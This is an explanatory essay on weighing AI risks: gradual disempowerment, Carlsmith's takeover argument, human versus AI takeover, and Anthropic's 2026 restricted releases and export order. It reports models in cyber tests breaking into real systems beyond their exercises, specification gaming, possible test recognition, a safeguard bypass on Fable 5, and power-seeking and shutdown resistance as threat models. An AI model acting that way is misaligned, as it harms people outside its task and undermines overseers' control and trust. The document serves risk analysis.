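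Aligned AI might prevent gradual disempowerment by warning people in time. The problem would be much harder to miss if every shareholder had an honest adviser more capable than any human economist. A comment on the forum post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disputes the claim that nobody would know what to do even if technical alignment work fully succeeded.

However, a warning does not remove the competition between companies. Suppose an owner's AI honestly reports that owners will lose control if all companies automate completely, but that this company will go out of business if it alone holds back. The owner may fully understand the danger and still automate. The warning helps if owners or governments can make an agreement that binds everyone, and AI could help them negotiate and monitor it.

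It is also unclear why an owner with aligned AI would need to hold back. An automated company that obeys its shareholders can be just as efficient as one that doesn't, and can spend its profits later on what they want. The remaining danger is damage that is spread across many people. Shareholders need clean water too, but the owners of a polluting factory receive its profits and suffer only a small part of the harm. Governments already use environmental law to deal with this problem. Whether automated capitalism is possible with aligned AI therefore depends mostly on whether governments can still make companies obey the law.

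### Above or below AI takeover

Butterick thinks this kind of risk deserves more attention than others because it requires neither malicious people nor malfunctioning AI, only AI that strengthens existing trends. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment could reasonably rank automated capitalism above takeover, since a solution would remove most of the takeover risk but might leave the competition in place. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives this view some support, guessing that if AGI turns out badly, the most likely outcome is a "hot mess" with no single cause. But that category can combine many kinds of failure, including misuse, so it is much broader than automated capitalism.

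Humans could lose influence over the economy without any technical failure, but this would require a political failure, so it isn't necessarily likely. Voters, owners and governments in many countries would all have to let it continue while they could still stop it. An AI takeover might happen too quickly for anyone to respond, whereas people have dealt with child labour, monopolies and leaded petrol slowly, after years of visible harm.

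*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post from August 2025, doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important separate risk. It argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misalignment or leave power with a few people, and it identifies no version that avoids both and is as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. It allows for one distinct case, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. The earlier stories largely fit this criticism. Christiano assumes that alignment fails, and the companies in Critch's story have opaque objectives that turn out to conflict with human survival. The present evidence better supports ranking automated capitalism below takeover as a separate risk, and treating competition as something that makes both takeover and power concentration more likely.

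The slowness of this process is less reassuring if AI makes companies grow faster. In the example of the two firms, the human-managed company took 45 years to fall to a tenth of the market because its rival grew by 5% a year. If AI let the rival grow by 5% a month, the same decline would take less than four years, shorter than the term of many parliaments.

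## AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power that nobody meant to give them. An automated economy, on the other hand, could stop serving people even if every AI system in it did what its owner asked. Leading AI scientists disagree about whether to take the risk of a takeover seriously. Bales points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top prize in computing, has called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The other two winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are worried about it.

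### What people would lose

In Bales' analysis, AI systems gain power when they acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as money or control of useful technology. People don't automatically lose power when this happens, so Bales separately describes three possibilities for what they would lose.

*Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach's power to decide how the team trains is legitimate because the players consent and benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

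A takeover could involve one of these losses without the others. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI. One of them, Daniel Filan, imagined AI systems that run the world economy and leave humans something like a wildlife preserve ("We get Australia"). People there might live comfortably but would have no say over the rest of the world. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to become extremely powerful, and considers the case for expecting this speculative.

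Takeover is also different from extinction, though each makes the other more likely. If AI systems that don't care about people make the big decisions, humanity is no longer protected by decision-makers who want it to survive, and if humans die out, they lose their influence too. But people could survive a takeover, as in Filan's story. The LEAP forecasters estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, so their figures leave out any takeover that kills fewer people than that.

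A takeover could be sudden or slow. In a sudden takeover, an intelligence explosion gives AI decisive power before people can react. Four of McLean's experts thought such a rapid jump in ability likely, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in under a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years. In a slow takeover, many AI systems gradually gain power, and people fail to take it back. This can look like gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

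### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed arguments for worrying about takeover. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research. He considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans to achieve goals; and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

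The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | Product so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | AI progress could be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Simpler, specialised systems might do the same work |
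| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents would have warned people |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | People might contain the damage |
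| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI might create a good future anyway |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The disempowerment of humanity, in the fifth premise, would be a far more extreme outcome.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith published them in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Much of the first two premises has since come true. AI has beaten champion debaters at persuasion, which Carlsmith lists among the tasks that bring power. Companies also clearly want AI that can plan and act. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents that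 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally.

If the first two premises are certain and the other numbers stay the same, the product is about 10%. But the other numbers should probably change too. Carlsmith allowed for up to fifty years of progress on alignment when he gave the third premise 40%, and if powerful systems arrive much earlier, researchers will have had less time to solve the problem.

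### Why AI might seek power

Instrumental convergence is the argument's reason to expect AI with bad goals to seek power. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Carlsmith lists five subgoals that would help with almost any final goal: self-preservation (the subgoal in the coffee example), keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if it chooses actions because they promote some outcome. Some philosophers object that a system cannot have goals unless it cares about something, which may require a body and a place in society. Bales thinks this objection deserves some weight but isn't decisive, because future AI might meet the condition and could be dangerous even if it didn't. A chess program, for example, finds moves that beat its opponent without caring about winning.

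Simple AI systems have already learned to take control of resources. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to grab the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. This shows how a goal unrelated to resources can lead to a struggle over them. It is weak evidence about advanced AI, since the game was very simple and nobody trained the players to leave the blocks alone.

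Misaligned AI doesn't always seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town could die, but the system doesn't threaten humanity as long as it doesn't try to expand its control or keep people from replacing it.

Critics point out that people are intelligent, yet most don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this is partly because power is hard to get. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI far more capable than people might find many kinds of power that easy to gain. The reply is reasonable, but people also hold back because they think some ways of gaining power are wrong, and developers can try to train similar limits into AI.

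Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to an AI with bad goals, but not that training will produce an AI that seeks power for that reason. Carlsmith names the step from the first claim to the second as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk.

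### How training can produce goals nobody chose

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding behaviour they can measure, rather than by programming the goals directly, and the measure may differ from what they want. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated how well an AI grasped an object with a simulated hand, and the AI learned to place the hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

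Developers can easily fix such mistakes in a simple game, where they can see what went wrong. Fixing them is harder when the AI does work that its supervisors don't fully understand, because they may reward results that merely look good. Advanced AI is also useful largely because it finds solutions that people wouldn't think of, so developers cannot simply train this ability away.

Even a perfect measure might not produce the intended goal. Suppose developers train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI might learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody would notice until someone put the arrow elsewhere. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them other desires, such as for sex and status. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without passing on their genes.

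Developers could try to train AI to pursue only short-term goals, which would give it less reason to build up power. But people want AI to run companies and long experiments, and an AI with only short-term goals would probably be bad at both.

Alex Turner, one of McLean's experts, thinks the way AI has developed undermines this part of the argument. An older worry was that AI would follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results. But language models turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. A user can ask for a small program in a few words, without listing everything it shouldn't do, and usually gets what they had in mind.

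Turner's point is strong against the genie story, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an AI misunderstanding what people want. An AI could know exactly what its developers want and still pursue something else, just as a person can understand the tax code and evade taxes. The good behaviour of today's models is evidence that training works on tasks where people can judge the results, but weaker evidence that it works on tasks where they can't.

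### The tool objection

People who think of AI as a controllable tool would reject the argument at the second premise, because a tool has no plans of its own. Carlsmith gave this view some weight in 2021, noting that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, one might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of what is going on around it, but the cars of the time worked with little.

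However, several tools can together form an agent. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with separate systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of making the company rich, but the combined system plans and acts as if it did. People could check each step, but competition would push companies to remove the checks that slow them down.

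The spread of AI agents has weakened the objection as a prediction of what companies would build. A narrower objection remains, that agents may plan well but have no lasting goals beyond their current task. If so, they could do great damage during a task without ever trying to take over.

### Why not switch it off?

The safety researchers in Field's survey were much less confident than other experts that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Carlsmith doubts this mainly because a power-seeking AI would resist. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread and can't learn from attempts to remove it. People have long experience making dangerous machines safer after accidents, but much less experience with machines that work against them.

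Another expert in McLean's interviews, Adam Gleave, answered the common objection that an AI is just a "brain in a vat". He asked people to imagine what a thousand copies of themselves, a group larger than most academic departments, could do if they worked constantly. On this view, AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to become a serious threat. But a thousand people working together don't usually take over a country, so Gleave's example is more convincing as an argument that AI could do serious damage than that it could take permanent control.

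Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that people would keep or regain control even after power-seeking AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. He gave this estimate because he expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Such restraint has precedents. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

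Such corrections could fail in two main ways. If AI improves very fast, people may have too little time to learn from one failure before a worse one. And if safe AI costs more or works less well, competition gives companies and countries a reason to delay adopting it. Shutting down a dangerous system is therefore partly a political problem. Once someone notices the danger, they still have to persuade the people who profit from the system or depend on it to give it up.

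### What happens when six guesses are multiplied

Carlsmith's method can make the risk look too small. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People must also estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true, which is hard to imagine fully. The fifth premise concerns a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody prevented it despite the warnings. Someone who fully pictured that world might put the chance of losing control well above 40%.

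A takeover could also happen if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points to his estimate for such cases.

The method can also make the risk look too big. A detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is, and Carlsmith admits that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also says that most of the people he talks to about the subject are already worried about it.

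Carlsmith merged the six premises into three to check whether the number of premises mattered. He gave the three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. The check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The result depends more on small changes to the inputs than on the number of steps. Raising the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises by 15 percentage points each increases the result from 5% to 12%, and lowering them by the same amount reduces it to 1.5%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for all the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%. The calculation is therefore more useful for locating disagreements than for measuring the risk. For example, a critic might accept every other estimate but see only a 5% chance that alignment will be as hard as the third premise states. The overall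 risk would then be 0.6%.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has become slightly more worried about its own systems. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company's own *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

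In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on an internal version of that report, so it was not an independent test of the models.

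Reassurance based on AI's limited abilities may not hold for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is a broader claim because research also involves choosing what to work on. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

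AI does not yet seem able to do research entirely by itself. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate several-week research projects at the frontier of AI. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended project, chose poor measures of success. But METR's tests were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure. The main reason for calling the risk low is that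 AI can't yet automate research, and that reason is becoming weaker and harder to check.

In several incidents, AI models have done real harm that nobody asked for. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

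Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem fits Carlsmith's account of how a goal can lead to behaviour its designers never intended. But the models' actions were aimed at finishing a short exercise that people had given them, and nothing suggests they were aimed at lasting control. The incidents make it harder to argue that AI simply does what its developers intend, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will seek power for itself.

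### Why some experts rank takeover first and others rank it low

Misaligned takeover was the most common story of disaster in McLean's interviews. Seven of the 17 experts accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have disagreed, since the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. McLean had expected less opposition. Everyone he asked was already at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, which may make the story look more widely accepted than it is. But he could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about takeover, so his sample may also understate support. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

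People who rank takeover first do so because of its scale and permanence, and because the AI could adapt to attempts to stop it. A takeover would affect everyone, including people in countries that had banned the technology. An AI that had gained power to pursue a goal would also have a reason to keep that power, unlike a terrorist who wants only to destroy. Takeover can therefore rank first by expected harm even if its probability is small. If a takeover killed everyone, a 1% chance of it would amount to about 80 million expected deaths.

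Critics answer that multiplying a huge harm by a made-up probability proves little. No AI has ever taken over a country, or even come close, whereas fraud, discrimination and dictatorship have long histories. The lack of precedent is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a weaker reason to expect the risk to be tiny, because AI capable of a takeover has probably never existed and a permanent takeover could happen only once.

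Their doubts about goals are harder to answer. Turner thinks an AI could take over, but only if a person ordered it to. That would be misuse or a human takeover, since the AI would be following orders. Nora Belrose, another of McLean's experts, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more concerned about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. She expected any AI takeover to come from a military AI, which would already have weapons, rather than from a commercial chatbot.

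Researchers can test part of this disagreement before anyone builds an AI capable of a takeover. If they gave increasingly capable agents long tasks in which extra power would help, and the agents reliably stayed within the limits set for them, the third premise would look much less likely. The 2026 incidents are evidence for the premise, but they involved short tasks with the usual safeguards off. Tests on long tasks would still leave some doubt, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

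## Control by AI or by a few people, and remedies that trade one risk for another

An AI takeover and a human takeover could both leave almost everyone permanently without power, so safety researchers often weigh one against the other. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar notes that some people see both as forms of power concentration rather than as separate risks. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, she adds that many scenarios will involve some of each, and that neither is obviously much worse.

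People who do rank them may mean that one is likelier, that it would be worse, or that it is more neglected.

### Which is likelier, and which is more neglected

Whether AI or a small group of people is more likely to take over depends heavily on alignment. If researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but a would-be dictator gets a tool he can trust. Otherwise, he has to worry that the AI will turn on him. The safety leaders polled in February 2026 wanted more work on human takeover, but they weren't asked whether it was more likely than AI takeover.

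As of March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* put AI takeover first and AI-enabled power grabs second, ahead of pandemics. It ranks problems by scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. It puts AI so high mainly because very capable AI may arrive soon, could cause harm as severe as extinction, and could affect all future generations. These reasons explain why AI ranks above global health better than they explain why AI takeover ranks above power grabs, since a permanent dictatorship would also affect future generations.

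80,000 Hours keeps power grabs in second place mostly because of uncertainty. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* says the organisation isn't sure how likely or severe power grabs could be, and that they might add little extra danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list. But it also says that working on power grabs might be even more important than working on AI takeover, because so few people work on them.

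80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while only a few dozen work on AI-driven power concentration. If that few dozen is 40, and the value of one more person is the size of the problem divided by the number already working on it, AI takeover would have to be 25 times as big a problem as power concentration for the next person to do as much good there. A commenter on Hadshar's post, whose team at the funder Coefficient Giving pays for career changes, considers power concentration an equal or greater risk and hopes ten times as many people will be working on it by 2027.

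The calculation assumes that the two problems are equally solvable and that the people who start working on them do no harm. 80,000 Hours doubts the second assumption because publishing detailed routes to power could give ambitious people ideas, and if everyone suspects everyone else of plotting, some may try to strike first. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

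*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Amodei ranks some of the people who might abuse AI and calls AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, Axios reports. The ranking covers possible human rulers, so it doesn't settle whether any of them would be worse than an AI.

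### Why a human ruler could be worse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He gives his reasons in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough note.

Davidson starts with how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people can still benefit from both. Developers, by contrast, reward AI for being helpful, harmless and honest, and they can monitor its behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than a society can monitor a person. He thought the models of early 2025 were already kinder and more honest than most people.

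Experiments give this view some support. A commenter on the forum version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, quotes a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game that rewards betrayal, compared with 37% for people. In a different game, though, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another. The commenter points out that the models had nothing to gain or lose. The results therefore don't show how a model would act if it controlled a country.

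Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some might be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no reason to torment them. Human rulers have committed terrible crimes against people they already controlled. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

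Davidson concedes that many cruel people are cruel because they gain something from it. A ruler with no rivals and almost unlimited wealth would have less to gain from cruelty, so he might behave better once he felt secure. But feeling secure wouldn't restrain someone who acts out of spite or fanaticism.

Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence, since an AI able to seize the world would probably be too intelligent to make a disastrous mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. The advantage is smaller than it seems because a human ruler could ask an AI for advice, though he might ignore it.

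### Why an AI ruler could be worse

Any AI that takes over is unlikely to be typical either, since its training must have failed in some way. This can reverse the comparison. As an invented example, suppose a score of +10 means very kind values and −10 means very harmful ones.

| | Decent majority (80 of 100) | Dangerous minority (20 of 100) | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +2 | −4 | +0.8 |
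| AI systems | +6 | −8 | +3.2 |

The average AI is better than the average person. But if only the dangerous minority of each group seizes power, an AI ruler scores −8 and a human ruler −4. The AI ruler is worse because AI values vary more. This greater variation is plausible because people know much less about the values of future AI than about each other's.

Davidson makes this point himself but partly withdraws it, because he argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects limits, and less on whether its long-term goals are good. An AI with kind goals might take over because it expects to run the world better than people do. Suppose that all the dangerous AI systems in the example would seize power, along with one in ten of the decent ones. Those 28 systems would have an average score of −4, the same as the human rulers. If more than one in ten of the decent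 systems would seize power, the average AI ruler would be better than the average human one. The comparison depends on how often training produces an AI with good goals but no restraint, which nobody knows.

The AI's goals might make no sense to people. Davidson doubts this, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI share. A critic commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replies that AI often learns something other than what its trainers intended, citing a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Another commenter objects that an unintended goal can still be easy to understand, as identifying rulers is. The critic expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but admits having no strong evidence.

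Davidson is more worried about a change in how developers train AI. Future systems may spend most of their training on tasks that software scores automatically, which could teach them to make steady progress and avoid anything unnecessary. If an AI with those drives ruled the world, it might waste much of the future on things that are worthless to people. He still expects such an AI to create a lot of value, because developers would also train it to be helpful and honest.

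The critic also argues that an AI takeover is much more likely than a takeover by a few people to end in human extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Most human desires beyond food and shelter involve other people, so even a dictator who wants everyone to cower needs other people to be alive, while an AI might not need anyone.

A third participant is less sure that the dictator would spare people, since he would have less reason to once AI had replaced his soldiers and workers. He might even prefer AI companions, who could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human. The critic answers that extinction would still be far worse than a brutal regime with some survivors, because they or their descendants might one day improve things.

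This is probably the best reason to consider AI takeover worse, though it is weaker if AI could enforce a dead dictator's wishes forever, and some people would rather die than live under a ruler who tortured them. Davidson's main argument seems weaker, because it relies on training having made the AI decent, and an AI takeover would be most likely where that training had failed. But training could fail only slightly, and one commenter notes that alignment research matters most when success is close, and that an AI that escaped control then would probably keep some human values.

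### How remedies conflict

Even people who agree on a ranking may find that a remedy for one risk increases another.

| Remedy | How it helps | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the strongest models to approved users | Fewer people can misuse them | A few organisations get abilities that others lack |
| Publish the weights of strong models | No company or government can monopolise them | Criminals can use them, and nobody can recall them |
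| Make AI obey its operator perfectly | AI is less likely to seize power for itself | A dictator no longer needs willing soldiers and officials |
| Merge rival AI projects into one | Developers no longer have to cut corners on safety to keep up | No rival can check whoever runs the project |
| Give governments more control over AI companies | Executives find it harder to seize power | Officials find it easier |

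A single project might also reduce the risk of war if it left one country with overwhelming power. But 80,000 Hours warns that reaching that point could be dangerous, because companies and states that expect only one winner may take bigger risks to avoid losing.

Obedience is also less simple than the table suggests. Developers could train AI to follow the law, so that a robot soldier would refuse to join a coup. They could train the same robot to refuse an order to storm a parliament but not to resist being switched off, which would address part of the concern of people who fear AI takeover and may worry about any machine that can refuse orders. Training AI to follow the law would protect a democracy better against a general attempting a coup than against a government that can rewrite the law.

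Restriction and open weights are harder to reconcile. Developers can offer a model over the internet with safeguards and withdraw it later, but they cannot withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied. Two decisions in 2026 about access to Anthropic's models show the practical effects of restriction.

### Anthropic's restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the partners that could use it for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million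 to open-source security groups.

The release gave defenders a head start. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Within about two months, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The benefits reached well beyond the partners, because anyone who installs a repaired program is safer.

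The programme still let some of the world's largest companies examine their own systems with the best tool available, while a small software company outside it had to wait for help. Anthropic chose the partners, although it had discussed the model with American officials. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme covered about one in a thousand.

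Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. This makes the restriction easier to justify as a temporary measure that gave defenders time to fix flaws without creating a lasting monopoly. But the decision about whether to restrict access comes up again with each new model, and the developer of the strongest one can keep giving the same partners a head start.

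### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model in its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* release. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was for a small group of defenders and had the safeguards lifted in some areas.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off access to both models for all its customers, including Americans (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

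| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations: Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more could join once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | General public: Fable 5. Small group of partners: Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers: Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations: Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Users worldwide: Fable 5. Approved US organisations: Mythos 5 |

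The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it says the government's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

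On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For the next five days, approved operators of American infrastructure could use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while the public could use neither it nor Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign hospital or power company in the programme therefore had to wait longer than an American one, regardless of its security record.

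The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that before this order, the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software remotely is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order left developers and their customers worried about how far the government would go.

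The government also influenced access without an order. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

With the June order, a government had a leading model withdrawn from customers worldwide at very short notice. Critics of the "just switch it off" argument might not have expected this, and it could reassure someone worried about AI takeover. But the developer cooperated and the model did not resist, so the case shows only that people can switch off an AI that isn't fighting back. The order would also have been useless against an open-weight model.

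Someone worried about power concentration could draw the opposite lesson from the same event. One department decided who could use a leading model, and its letter to Anthropic included no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. That process would make it harder for officials to favour their friends, but it might be slower in an emergency.

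### Measures that several camps can support

Outside audits help against takeover by AI and by a few people. An auditor who searches a model for hidden goals doesn't need to know whether an executive put them there or they arose by accident in training. Checks on who changed a model, and when, would also make it harder for a person or an AI to tamper with its successor. These audits are less useful against a leader who openly orders AI to obey him, because there is no secret to uncover.

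Better security inside AI companies is more of a trade-off. It keeps out thieves who would misuse a model and makes it harder for insiders to plant a secret loyalty, but it also slows the spread of AI to others. 80,000 Hours expects better security to reduce power concentration overall. It also suggests that developers share models that are too dangerous to release widely with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no one group has sole access.

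Hadshar's preferred measure against several routes to power is transparency about who is using which AI abilities, and with how much computing power. A sudden increase in one office's use could be a sign of a coup, a cyberattack or an AI acting without permission. Whistleblower protections would help outsiders learn about such an increase.

Clearer rules could also prevent another dispute like the one in June. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. With an agreed scale, a government could justify withdrawing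 a model over a dangerous flaw, but would find it harder to justify doing so over a minor one.

Who carries out the tests also matters. After the June order, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its most powerful models for testing before release. This gives the public a check on the company, but it also gives one government an early look at tools that could help it attack others or watch its own citizens. Adding auditors who answer to different institutions or countries would keep most of the safety benefit and make the early access harder to abuse.

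## Harms happening now or catastrophes that may come

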